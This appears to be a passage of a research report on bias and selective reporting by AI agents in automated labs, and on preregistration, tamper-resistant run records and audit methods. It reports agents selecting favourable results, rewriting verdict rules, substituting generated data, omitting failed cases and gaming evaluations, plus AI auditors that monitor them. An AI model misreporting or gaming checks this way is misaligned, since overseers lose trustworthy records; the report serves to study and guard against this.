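Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agents a much stronger instruction. It asked them to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. They then compared the estimates with the written conclusions:

| Agent | Significant estimates in favour of the hypothesis, neutral prompt | Same, confirmatory prompt | Runs that supported the hypothesis, neutral prompt | Same, confirmatory prompt |
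|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18.7% | 26.0% | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 23.4% | 24.7% | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude's estimates changed only slightly between the neutral and confirmatory prompts, but its verdict almost completely reversed, mainly because it more often failed to state what would count as support. Under the neutral prompt, 9 of its 20 plans had no explicit rule for the verdict, and 2 of those 9 runs supported the hypothesis. Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 plans had no rule, and at least 10 of those runs supported it. Some runs also loosened a rule. One switched to counting the estimates that pointed in the right direction, significant or not.

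The agents were prompted to select favourable results, so the experiment measures obedience more than spontaneous bias. It also shows that an auditor who checks only the numbers can miss a false conclusion. It would be safer to have a program produce the verdict by applying a fixed rule to the estimates, and to let the agent explain the verdict but not change it.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) argues that reliable analysis needs both the ability to find the right answer and the integrity to hold to it under pressure. Testing an agent's accuracy under neutral prompts measures only the ability.

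A hostile reviewer meant as a safeguard can introduce its own bias. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four made-up studies and varied the instructions, collecting 30 responses for each combination. When the study showed a clear effect, 97% of responses to a prompt for brutal criticism wrongly cast doubt on the effect, compared with none under neutral instructions. When a study was too small to settle the question, every response to a prompt to search for significance reached a wrong conclusion, but most overstated the evidence for no effect rather than claiming a positive one.

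In a third study, a difference in response length explained the apparent effect. The model identified this problem under all four instructions, probably because the summary made it obvious. Another language model judged all the responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, an operator who adds a critical agent should also give it some sound results to check that it can accept them.

### When agents disagree without a motive

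Agents can reach different answers even when nobody pushes them towards a particular one. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked them six questions about how the market had changed. The agents worked separately, 100 using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Claude Opus 4.6.

One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety of the 150 agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 5% a year. Both answers can be correct, because the average price of a share rose. Another question, about the gap between buying and selling prices, defined its measure more closely. All 150 agents found that the gap had fallen, and half of their estimates lay within 0.43 percentage points of each other.

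The model also influenced the choice of method. Among the Sonnet agents, 87% used one statistic to judge how efficiently the market set prices, while every Opus agent used another. Ten agents that share a model may therefore agree because the model tends to choose the same method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent researchers.

Written criticism from AI reviewers hardly changed the spread of results. After the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents using certain measures, although it grew on two of the six questions. Many agents also switched to the methods in those reports. Where the agents came to agree, they did so by copying highly rated reports, which may or may not have used the best methods.

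A laboratory has the same difficulty with words such as "stable". A catalyst could count as stable because it keeps most of its activity after ten uses or because it survives a long time at high temperature, and the ranking of two catalysts could depend on which measure is used. The operator can give the question and data to several agents, preferably with different underlying models, and compare the measures they choose. The first stage of Gao and Xiao's experiment typically cost $3.17 per agent, so this check is cheap compared with most laboratory work. If the answers differ because the measures differ, the operator needs to choose the measure that fits the purpose, since averaging results such as a 6% rise and a 5% fall would answer neither question.

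### How far these results apply to physical laboratories

These experiments took place entirely on computers, and most involved social science or machine learning. Some kinds of selection are harder in physical experiments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that trying another configuration in a purely computational experiment takes almost no resources, which removes a natural limit on searching for a good result. A robot needs time and materials for every extra run, so an agent using one has fewer chances to try again for a different result.

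But this limit applies only to new runs. Once a robot has produced the data, an agent can reanalyse them as cheaply as survey data. Each of Miao's agents tried 100 analyses in about 15 minutes, for $1.68.

The scope for selecting results depends on the measurement and the question. A campaign that records full spectra, several properties and changes over time leaves many more choices about what to report than one that maximises a single yield measured in a fixed way. Asher and colleagues found that more flexible studies produced larger distortions, and this probably applies here too. Random assignment of treatments helps with causal questions but does not prevent selective reporting. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated randomised trial, agents still found false effects by choosing among the outcomes.

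A laboratory can also usually repeat the experiment, unlike someone studying an old survey. If an agent selects purity at 90 °C from six comparisons, the chemist can make new runs and test only that comparison. A false effect would then pass 5% of the time. The new runs protect against selection in the first analysis, but not against an instrument or program that repeats its error.

The closed loop adds a risk that most of these experiments did not include. Miao's agents chose new analyses of the same data. A laboratory agent that favours one explanation can also choose the next runs, so an early analytical choice may determine which data it collects. The growth of the gap over ten rounds makes this plausible, but it does not show how large the effect would be with a robot. Noise-free or frequently repeated measurements might correct the agent quickly, whereas with noisy ones it could keep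 its initial explanation for a long time.

### Whether published speed-ups reflect selection

Developers of self-driving laboratories often report how much faster their system is than people or a simpler method. Selective reporting can create such a speed-up even when the system has no advantage. Suppose an old and a new search method each need 30 runs on average to reach a target, with a standard deviation of 10 runs between campaigns. If a laboratory runs five campaigns with the new method and reports the fastest, it will take about 18 runs on average. Compared with the old method's average of 30, the new method looks 1.6 times as fast. If the laboratory also runs three campaigns with the old method and reports the slowest, the new method looks about twice as fast.

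The choice of baseline can have a similar effect even when every campaign is reported. An expert may spend weeks adjusting the new method while leaving the old one on its default settings. A comparison with a published result can also mix the effect of the search method with differences in equipment, ingredients and starting knowledge. The GPT-5 protein project has this weakness because its baseline cost came from another group's published figures, but that does not show that Smith and colleagues chose the baseline to make their result look better.

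"Faster" can also mean different things. The A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If chemists learned something new from only 5% of its samples, but from every sample made by hand, the laboratory would produce useful results only five times as fast. Other comparisons count the runs needed to reach a target, which ignores the time each run takes. A developer who calculates several such ratios and publishes the largest is choosing among outcomes, just as the chemist did with yield and purity.

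The dye experiment by Qin and colleagues is a fairer comparison, because both methods had the same equipment and budget and the researchers reported the campaign that failed. But it included only three pairs of campaigns. If the two methods were equally good, a method named in advance would still win all three by luck one time in eight.

Most of the speed-ups described here do not rule out that laboratories selected successful campaigns or weak baselines, though none establishes that they did. To rule this out, a laboratory would have to report every campaign it started, including those it abandoned, and give both methods the same budget and a similar amount of tuning. It should also repeat each method several times. If the number of runs a campaign needs has a standard deviation of 10, five campaigns per method would give the estimated difference between methods a 95% margin of error of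 about 12 runs, so a true saving of 10 runs could easily go undetected. Twenty campaigns per method would reduce the margin to about six runs.

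## What to fix in advance and what to record for every run

A promise to report every campaign is convincing only if outsiders can check which campaigns the laboratory started and what it wanted to test. Preregistration provides part of that check. Before the data exist, researchers deposit a dated, fixed statement of the hypothesis, methods and decision rules with a third party. An audit trail provides the rest. It is a complete, time-ordered record of runs, decisions and changes, and the system cannot rewrite it.

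### Registering a policy instead of a list of runs

The temperature robot's operator can't register a list of 20 temperatures, because the 13th depends on the first 12 results. But the operator can register the policy, meaning the rule that turns the results so far into the next run:

next run = policy(results so far, random seed)

If the policy is an ordinary program and its code, settings and random seed are fixed in advance, its choice of runs depends only on the instrument's readings. An outsider can later give the program the first 12 results, for example, and check that it proposes the same 13th run that was recorded.

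Suppose the chemist normally runs the reaction at 70 °C and thinks that somewhere between 80 and 90 °C would be better. The registration could look like this:

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The yield is highest between 80 and 90 °C |
| Rival | The yield is higher still in a window above 100 °C that is at least 6 °C wide |
| Code | Version 2.3 of the control software, with a copy attached |
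| Starting runs | 40, 60, 80, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 °C |
| Surrogate model | Gaussian process with a prior mean of 60%, noise of 2 points and a length scale of 3 to 30 °C, estimated from the data |
| Acquisition function | Expected improvement over the model's highest prediction |
| Random runs | Runs 10, 14 and 18, anywhere from 40 to 120 °C |
| Random seed | The winning numbers of the next national lottery draw |
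| Exclusion rule | Exclude and repeat any run in which the pressure passes 3 bar, whatever its yield; pause after three exclusions |
| Stopping rule | End the search after 20 valid runs |
| Success test | Make eight new runs at the temperature with the highest predicted yield and eight at 70 °C, in random order. The hypothesis passes if that temperature is between 80 and 90 °C and beats 70 °C by more than 2 points on average |

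The starting runs above 100 °C are 5 °C apart so that the rival's window cannot fall between them. In the success test, the difference between two averages of eight runs has a standard error of one point, so if the two temperatures were equally good, the hoped-for one would come out more than two points ahead only about 2% of the time. Taking the seed from a lottery draw prevents the operator from trying many seeds in a simulation and registering the most convenient one.

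An operator who asks language models for a rival hypothesis may get less variety than expected. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models to propose new hypotheses that extended published papers. For materials science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten different models contained 3.6.

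A language-model agent is harder to register because it may answer the same prompt differently each time, and its provider may withdraw the model. The operator can still register the model's version, its full instructions, its tools, the notes it starts with and the decisions it is allowed to make. A fixed program, rather than the agent, should apply the success test.

Policies sometimes have to change during a campaign, for example when a seal starts to melt at 120 °C. The operator then files a dated amendment before the next run, giving the reason and stating which results were already known. The report should show the runs before and after the amendment separately.

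### Whether registration changes results

Most of the evidence comes from psychology, where researchers use two kinds of registration. In ordinary preregistration, they file a plan that nobody has to review. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan before data collection and agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced this format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

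*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 71 Registered Reports with the first in 152 standard papers. *Registered reports* examined an early version of the format in parapsychology, the study of claims such as extrasensory perception. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 studies with ordinary preregistrations to 193 unregistered studies on similar topics. It also summarises comparisons by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, both of which mixed Registered Reports and ordinary preregistrations.

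| Comparison | Type of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| *Registered reports* (parapsychology) | Registered Reports | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration | 69% | 68% |

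If extrasensory perception does not exist, about 5% of parapsychology tests should be significant at the usual threshold. The rate in the registered studies is compatible with that (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), but the rate in the unregistered studies is far higher.

The gap disappears in the one comparison limited to ordinary preregistration. This suggests that much of the benefit of Registered Reports comes from outside review and guaranteed publication, but the comparison has weaknesses. Van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly all the results in the unregistered papers, but only those that matched a registered hypothesis in the preregistered papers. Also, if the rate in unregistered studies is 68%, their 99% confidence interval is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 55% to 79% in preregistered ones.

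Preregistered studies did differ in other ways. They justified their sample size with a power analysis more often (55% vs. 23%) and had a larger median sample (216 vs. 116). Toth and colleagues found that more of them had a stopping rule (43% vs. 2% of unregistered studies) and discussed excluded data (78% vs. 51%). Registration may not have caused these differences, because careful researchers may be more likely to register. Those who register can also be a small minority. *The Uptake of Preregistration* found preregistrations for only 201 of 2,006 sports-science articles (10%). Authors may also choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, which would lower the share of positive results.

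Many registered plans are too vague to prevent selection. Of 35 preregistered meta-analyses in *Transparency in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses*, only ten explained how they would handle several effect sizes from one study. Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, or 28% of its sample, had followed their plan or disclosed every change. In an earlier study of the journal *Psychological Science*, the figure was 18%.

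A closed-loop system could avoid some of these problems. The acquisition function must be specified exactly to run as code, and a program can compare every run with the registered policy. But the operator still decides which campaigns to register, and a report can still omit the registered test. None of these studies examined a self-driving laboratory, so the size of the benefit there is unknown.

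In an experiment described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated Registered Reports much higher than standard papers for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. Some researchers still worry that registration discourages original work. An operator can register only the final test and leave the search free, as long as the report describes the search as exploratory.

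### Two proposals for research with AI

Bisht and colleagues propose a central, machine-readable registry for hypotheses generated by AI. An AI system would have to file each hypothesis before starting any simulation or automated test. It could do this with a single automatic request, which would remove most of the extra work that puts off human researchers. The registry would also preserve failed ideas, which future systems could learn from.

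Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to get laboratories to agree on such a registry and use it. Even with a registry, if a system files 500 false hypotheses and tests each at the 5% level, about 25 will pass, each with a valid registration. Readers therefore need to see how many hypotheses the system filed and the outcome of each. The registry should also link each hypothesis to the runs that tested it, or a system could finish a test and file the hypothesis afterwards.

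In a study where a language model classifies the data, a researcher can try prompts on existing data until one gives the result they want, then register that prompt. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the prompt, settings and analysis, along with rules for which future models are eligible, and then running the analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

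They tested the idea with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one task, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, in data where the second day was lower about half the time. A combination counted as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

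A combination that succeeded on one model usually failed on the next, in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The researchers then preregistered their own test on 25 March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks. Of the apparent hacks, 73% failed on the next model, but about 69% would have failed even if the prompts had no effect, because a model guessing at random on 100 pairs of days would score at least 53% about 31% of the time. The method may still be useful, since registration should catch lucky results too, but new data could also catch them. A laboratory that can make new runs has less need to wait for a new model, unless it also uses a language model to read its measurements, because a prompt that suits one model's quirks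 would distort the new readings as well.

### What to record for each run

A registration shows what the operator planned, and the run record shows what happened. This is a possible record for one run of the temperature robot:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier, issued before the run | Run 13, issued at 10:02 |
| Settings and who or what chose them | 86 °C, chosen by the optimizer, version 2.3 |
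| Prediction, saved before the outcome | Yield of 80 ± 1% |
| Alternatives considered | 83 °C and 89 °C, with their acquisition scores |
| Raw instrument file | The detector's full curve, before any processing |
| Status | Completed (other options: planned, running, failed, stopped) |
| Reason code for exclusion | None; highest pressure 1.2 bar |
| Every analysis | 11:15, yield 79%; 14:20, yield 81% after a change to the peak's boundaries |
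| Who or what made each change, and why | Peak-reading software, version 1.4, at the operator's request, because two peaks overlapped |

Consecutive identifiers make missing runs visible. If the laboratory issued 48 identifiers and reports 44 results, it has to explain the other four. Issuing identifiers only after successful runs would hide crashes and cancelled runs.

The prediction should include its uncertainty, since 80 ± 1% is a much riskier prediction than 80 ± 20%. A language-model agent should also state its confidence in its hypothesis before and after the run. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the logs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. An auditor can detect such failures only if the record contains both confidence statements.

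The list of alternatives shows whether the system passed over a run that could have refuted its hypothesis. An optimizer can save its five highest-scoring settings. An agent can list the experiments it considered, but this list, like its stated reasons, may not reflect what determined its choice.

Keeping every analysis of a run matters most when reanalysis changes the result. In the example, moving the peak's boundaries raised the yield by two points. The change may be correct, but an auditor will want to know whether the operator made similar changes to runs with unwelcome results.

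### Making the record hard to rewrite

Append-only storage lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. A correction becomes a new entry that refers to the old one, so both remain visible. This protects the record against accidents and against an agent with ordinary access, but an administrator may be able to turn it off.

Hash chaining makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and in a hash chain each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one. As a toy example, multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the run's temperature and yield, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes the yield of run 2 from 64% to 74%:

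| Run | Temperature | Yield | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 °C | 33% | 073 | 073 |
| 2 | 60 °C | 64% | 387 | 397 |
| 3 | 80 °C | 78% | 155 | 465 |
| 4 | 100 °C | 76% | 981 | 591 |

Anyone who kept the number 981 can tell that the record has changed. This toy rule is easy to cheat, because raising a yield by one point and lowering the temperature by one degree still gives 981. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

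A person who controls the whole record could change one entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, so the laboratory should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a trusted timestamping service. The service adds the time, digitally signs the fingerprint and time together, and returns the result. The signed timestamp proves that the record existed in that form at that time, without revealing its contents. A daily timestamp cannot prove that a prediction came before a result from the same day, so important predictions need their own timestamps.

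These methods protect entries after someone has made them, but they do not show that the entries are true or complete. An operator could keep separate chains for two campaigns and publish only the better one. Outsiders can detect this only if each campaign was publicly registered before it started.

### Why instruments should write their own records

An agent should not write the record others use to judge it. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced the supplied data with data it had generated, and Braun's coding agent omitted nine timed-out cases from its summary. These problems would have been much harder to find if the agents' own reports had been the only record.

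In a safer arrangement, the program that schedules the robot issues the identifiers. The instrument's computer saves each raw file directly to storage that the agent can read but not change. The agent submits its predictions and its reasons through a separate service that can only add entries. The agent should have no administrator password and no tool for running code on the computer that holds the record.

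Drug regulators recommend similar separation for people. In its draft rules on computerised systems, PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, prefers validated direct transfer of instrument data over manual copying. It would also deny administrator rights to anyone involved in the manufacturing work.

An agent can influence what an instrument measures even when the output is recorded directly. At the A-Lab, scans that started at 10° could not show a revealing peak at 9.3°. The record should therefore include every command sent to the instrument, with the range and duration of each scan.

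### What existing standards cover

The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard, published in 2013, is a general vocabulary for describing where data came from. It links entities, such as data files, to the activities that used or produced them and to the people or software responsible. A laboratory could use it to connect a reported yield to the raw curve and to the software version that read the curve.

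ESAMP (Statt et al., 2023) is a database design for materials laboratories that stores each sample's history as a series of events. If a robot measures a catalyst, heats it and measures it again, ESAMP distinguishes the two states, so nobody mistakes the second measurement for a repeat of the first.

Drug makers face stricter rules. In the United States, the regulation 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records, and the FDA published further guidance on data integrity in 2018. In the European Union, Annex 11 of the manufacturing guidelines covers computerised systems. Regulators are revising Annex 11 and have published a draft of a new annex on AI, PIC/S's *Annex 22*.

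| Standard | What it asks for | What it omits for closed loops |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Links between data, activities and those responsible, in a common format | Predictions, rejected alternatives and protection against rewriting |
| ESAMP | The order of events in each sample's history | Why the system chose a run, and which others it considered |
| US Part 11 and FDA guidance | A secure, time-stamped log of operators' actions, with old values kept; a documented scientific reason for excluding data | Predictions and the reasons for software's choices |
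| Draft Annex 11 | A locked log of who changed what, when and why; review by someone not involved in the work | Actions that software takes without a person |
| Draft Annex 22 | A test plan and pass criteria set in advance; reasons for excluding test data; a count of how often each test set has been used | Models that keep learning during use, and generative AI |

The current (2011) version of Annex 11 only tells companies to consider an audit trail based on risk, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*. The 2025 draft would make one mandatory for systems that control processes or handle data, but the trail would have to log "all manual user interactions". A change an agent makes to how software reads a peak isn't manual, so a company could follow this wording without recording it.

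Other rules also assume that a person makes each change. Slides from the Danish Medicines Agency (2024) quote international guidance that laboratories testing product safety should be able to link all changes to the persons making them. A closed-loop laboratory also needs to identify the model and its version. DNXT Solutions, a software vendor, admits in *The Problem Nobody Has Solved Yet* (2026) that its audit trail does not yet record which version of an AI model made a recommendation, or link one agent's action to the next agent's.

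Draft Annex 22 would keep most closed-loop systems out of critical drug manufacturing because it covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. A surrogate model that learns from each run fails the first condition, and language models generally fail the second. But the draft also calls for a count of how often a company has used each test set. That count would be valuable in any laboratory, because a model that passes on its 64th attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on its first.

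Neither EU text is final. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports about 2,900 comments on Annex 11, and GMP Publishing's *EMA* lists the last quarter of 2026 as the target for both annexes. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described Annex 22 as a draft. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop in June on whether safeguards could make generative and adaptive models acceptable, a question it was still considering when it announced the workshop in *Good manufacturing practice*.

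These drug rules do not bind an ordinary research laboratory, but drug manufacturers' experience with reviewing records is useful there too. The column in Pharmaceutical Online describes an AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked plausible to the staff who approved it. Reviewers noticed that one site never received a high rating only when they compared several months of ratings. The tool had not been trained on that site's data. Reviewers can find such patterns only if the record is searchable, so draft Annex 11 rejects flat, locked files as copies of an audit trail.

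### What the records cost

Storage is usually cheap. If each of the 29,527 recipes in the GPT-5 protein project produced one megabyte of data, and storage cost two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping everything would cost about 60 cents a month. The SHA-256 fingerprints would take less than one megabyte in total. If each recipe produced a gigabyte of images instead, storage would cost about $590 a month.

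Waiting for an eligible model can take more time. Under the proposal by Thomas and colleagues, a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next one. Ordinary preregistration does not seem to delay publication. Van den Akker and colleagues found that review took an average of 258 days for preregistered papers and 269 days for papers that were not preregistered.

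Setting up the software and reading the records take the most labour. At five minutes per run, reviewing every run in a 48-run campaign would take four hours, but reviewing all the GPT-5 recipes would take about 2,460. Draft Annex 11 recommends concentrating on the riskiest entries, which for a closed-loop laboratory include exclusions, re-analyses and changes to the policy. A reviewer should also check some runs picked at random, since a misread measurement may leave no unusual entry in the log.

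## How to audit a finished campaign

An auditor who has a complete record can start without using the robot. The easiest checks compare existing counts, and the most demanding one repeats the experiment. It makes sense to begin with the easy checks, because they sometimes make the harder ones unnecessary.

An invented campaign illustrates the first three checks. A laboratory reports that an additive raises the yield of a reaction. Its robot made 20 runs to find the best temperature, then 80 test runs at that temperature, 40 with the additive and 40 without, in random order. The average yield was 72.0% with the additive and 69.5% without. Individual runs have a standard deviation of five percentage points, so the difference of 2.5 points has a standard error of 1.1 points and a p-value of 0.025. Under the registered plan, the laboratory could exclude and repeat a run only if the pressure rose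 above 3 bar, and had to stop the test after 80 valid runs.

### Count the runs in several independent ways

The auditor first counts the runs using sources that the agent could not edit:

| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| Runs in the report | 100 |
| Heating cycles in the robot's log | 124 |
| Starting solution used, at 2 ml per run | 248 ml, enough for 124 runs |
| Raw instrument files | 117 |

The report leaves out 24 runs. Seven have no instrument file, and the robot's alarm log shows that a rack jammed each time before the measurement. Four of the seven contained the additive and three did not, so nothing suggests that the additive caused the jams. The other 17, all from the test, produced readings, but the laboratory left them out.

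Comparing the number of runs in the report with the number the robot made catches deleted runs, crashed scripts and unreported failures. If the report contained more runs than the robot had made, the auditor would suspect copied or simulated data.

The check misses runs made on another robot, and it misses whole campaigns if the auditor looks only at the reported campaign's dates. Reagent use is also a rough measure, since a 2% error in 248 ml is about 5 ml, or two to three runs. With good logs, the count takes a person a few hours, and a script can repeat it for later campaigns with almost no extra work.

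### Compare the registered plan with what happened

Next, the auditor gives the registered search program the recorded results one at a time and compares its choices with the robot's. In the invented campaign, 19 of the 20 search temperatures match. For the 12th run, the program chooses 104 °C, but the robot ran the reaction at 88 °C and nobody filed an amendment. The laboratory may have missed a better temperature, but the change cannot have created the additive's apparent effect, because the test used new runs.

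The exclusions are more serious. The pressure passed 3 bar in only five of the 17 excluded runs. An operator marked the other 12 as "suspected blockage", although the plan required the laboratory to keep them. The test therefore had 92 valid runs when it should have stopped at 80.

This comparison catches undeclared changes to the search, the exclusion rule, the stopping rule and the success test. It misses any bias that the plan itself permits, such as a rule that discards all low yields. A language-model agent's choices vary, so one mismatch is weak evidence, and the auditor has to rerun the decision many times to see how unusual the recorded choice was. For an ordinary program, the computing takes minutes, and the auditor spends most of the time reading amendments.

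### Test whether exclusions and repeats depend on the outcome

The raw files of the 12 wrongly excluded runs still exist. An analyst re-reads them blind, mixed with files from runs the laboratory kept. The auditor then counts a reading as unfavourable if the yield is below the median with the additive or above the median without it. By this definition, half of the 92 valid runs are unfavourable, so about six of the 12 excluded runs should be unfavourable.

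The auditor finds that the exclusions include five low-yield runs with the additive and five high-yield runs without it. If the exclusions had nothing to do with the yields, ten or more such runs would be excluded only 1.3% of the time. A blocked tube might explain the low yields, but it would hardly explain the high ones.

The excluded runs averaged 65% with the additive and 76% without it. When the auditor restores them, the difference between the groups shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.7 and the p-value rises from 0.025 to 0.48, so the data no longer support the report's main claim.

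The auditor can check repeats the same way, by comparing how often the laboratory repeated a run after a disappointing reading and after a welcome one. In this campaign, the laboratory replaced each of the 12 runs with a new one, so its repeats depended on the outcome too.

The test needs enough exclusions to make chance an unlikely explanation. If the laboratory had excluded only three runs, all three would be unfavourable by chance 12% of the time, compared with 3% for five out of five. The test also fails if the raw files are missing, and it cannot show whether anyone intended the bias. Re-reading a few dozen files usually takes less than a day.

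### How well AI auditors read the records

Reading the full log of an agent's work can take much longer. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes calling an agent's research auditable only if checking a claim takes far less effort than producing it. It describes how evaluators of an earlier AI research system spent hours tracing code and logs to work out what the system had actually optimized.

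Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this work. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for four faults in projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2: choosing easy datasets, leaking test data into training, misusing measures of accuracy, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. For each fault they assembled 200 examples, half of which contained it. They gave the model only the finished paper in one condition, and the paper, logs and code in the other.

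| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four faults | 51% | 74% |
| Cases of result selection caught | 32% | 67% |
| False alarms about result selection | 25% | 27% |

Verdicts based on the papers alone were little better than guessing, which would be correct 50% of the time. The logs and code helped most with detecting leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 46% to 80%.

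In practice, far fewer than half of campaigns may be biased. Suppose one in ten is, and an auditor with the same error rates checks 1,000 campaigns using logs and code. It flags 67 of the 100 biased campaigns and 243 of the 900 sound ones. Only 22% of the flagged campaigns are biased, compared with about 5% of the 690 that pass. If the auditor had only the papers, 12% of the flagged campaigns would be biased, hardly more than the 10% expected from picking campaigns at random. A flag from such an auditor is a reason to run further tests, but not to reject a result.

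These error rates come from an older model, and some of the examples were artificial. Leaked data and misused measures were rare or absent in the original projects, so the researchers inserted them by hand and changed the logs to match.

Newer auditors do better. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to go through an agent's log segment by segment and propose violations, and a different model to check each proposal against the evidence. It found 83% of the violations that experts had marked in 60 logs, and 87% of the violations it reported matched theirs.

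They then applied it to 300 new research runs and found at least one violation in 299 of them. Misreported work and inflated contributions made up 58% of the violations. The researchers had made some violations easy to commit, for example by leaving test files within the agents' reach, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. If almost every run contains a fault, finding one is of little use by itself, so the auditor has to ask whether correcting it would change the main result.

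*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports better results on a narrower task. Auditors from three model families checked five runs in which agents were known to have gamed their evaluation. All three caught every case and flagged none of 40 other runs. However, their instructions described the kinds of cheating that had appeared in those five runs, and with only five cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 45%.

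The way records are organised also affects how accurately an auditor can check claims. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors checked 50 claims from each of three research agents, including DiscoveryAgent. They were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records, which link claims to their sources, than with those of the other two agents, one of which had left a single folder of chronological logs, code and figures. The difference was larger for weaker auditing models, so a laboratory with well-organised records may be able to use a cheaper auditor.

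### Run null campaigns

A campaign's records show only what happened in that campaign. To find out how often the whole system reports false successes, the auditor can run null campaigns, in which any reported success is false. For example, the chemist could fill the additive's bottle with plain solvent without telling the system, then let it search, test and write its report as usual.

A physical null campaign costs as much as a real one. If 20 null campaigns produce no false success, the true false-success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the laboratory would need 59 null campaigns without a false success.

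A simulated version is much cheaper. The auditor connects the decision software to a program instead of the robot, and the program returns a randomly chosen stored reading for every run the software requests. This works even for settings the robot never ran, because the setting makes no difference in a null campaign. To simulate a campaign in which temperature affects the yield but the additive does not, the program can predict the yield from the temperature and add a randomly chosen measurement error. With 200 simulated campaigns, the auditor could estimate a false-positive rate of 5% to within about three percentage points.

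Gunsilius and colleagues used this approach to test analysis agents. Besides simulating the job-support trial, they took data from three published experiments, on a workplace wellness programme, financial information for working mothers, and ethical shopping. They shuffled who had received the treatment in the first two and invented a treatment for the third, so no real treatment effects remained. Given the same request for a compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 such datasets.

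Null campaigns catch false positives from any combination of stopping, analysis and reporting choices, including ones the auditor has not thought of. They don't show whether a particular real campaign was wrong. They also miss errors that occur only when there is a real signal, such as crediting an additive with an effect that another ingredient caused. Simulated null campaigns bypass the instruments, so they cannot detect a misread measurement.

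### Replay decisions with a different outcome

A physical experiment cannot restart from its earlier state. The sample has already reacted, the seals have aged and the room may be warmer. If the replayed system selects a temperature the robot never tried, there is no stored result to return. The auditor could use the surrogate model's prediction instead, but the replay would then include that model's errors.

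The auditor can replay one decision at a time by restoring the system's saved state and history from just before the decision and changing only the latest result. Suppose an agent excluded a run with a yield of 62% as a "suspected blockage". The auditor reruns that decision 50 times with the original reading and 50 times with a reading of 80%, leaving the pressure unchanged. Suppose the agent excludes the low reading 16 times and the high one four times. If the yield had no effect on the decision, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

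This method shows directly whether the run would have been counted if its result had been the opposite. It can also test decisions to repeat a run, stop the campaign or change how software reads a peak, and show whether a hypothesis in the agent's notebook affects its next choice.

An auditor who changes a yield in the history must also change every note and average that depends on it, so that the altered history is consistent. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents noticed when a dataset's description did not match the data, and spent part of their analysis trying to explain the difference. Replay also requires the original model.

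A decision that depends on the outcome can be justified, because a surprising result deserves a second look. The auditor should test the agent with equally surprising high and low readings to see whether it treats them alike. The agents in the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues cost $1.68 per session, and at that rate 100 replays would cost $168.

### Replay the analysis and correct its p-value

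Gunsilius and colleagues, whose four agents had reported false effects in 54% to 98% of null trials, turned replay into a statistical correction. It applies when an agent has explored a dataset, chosen one analysis and reported its p-value. The correction estimates how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on getting a low p-value:

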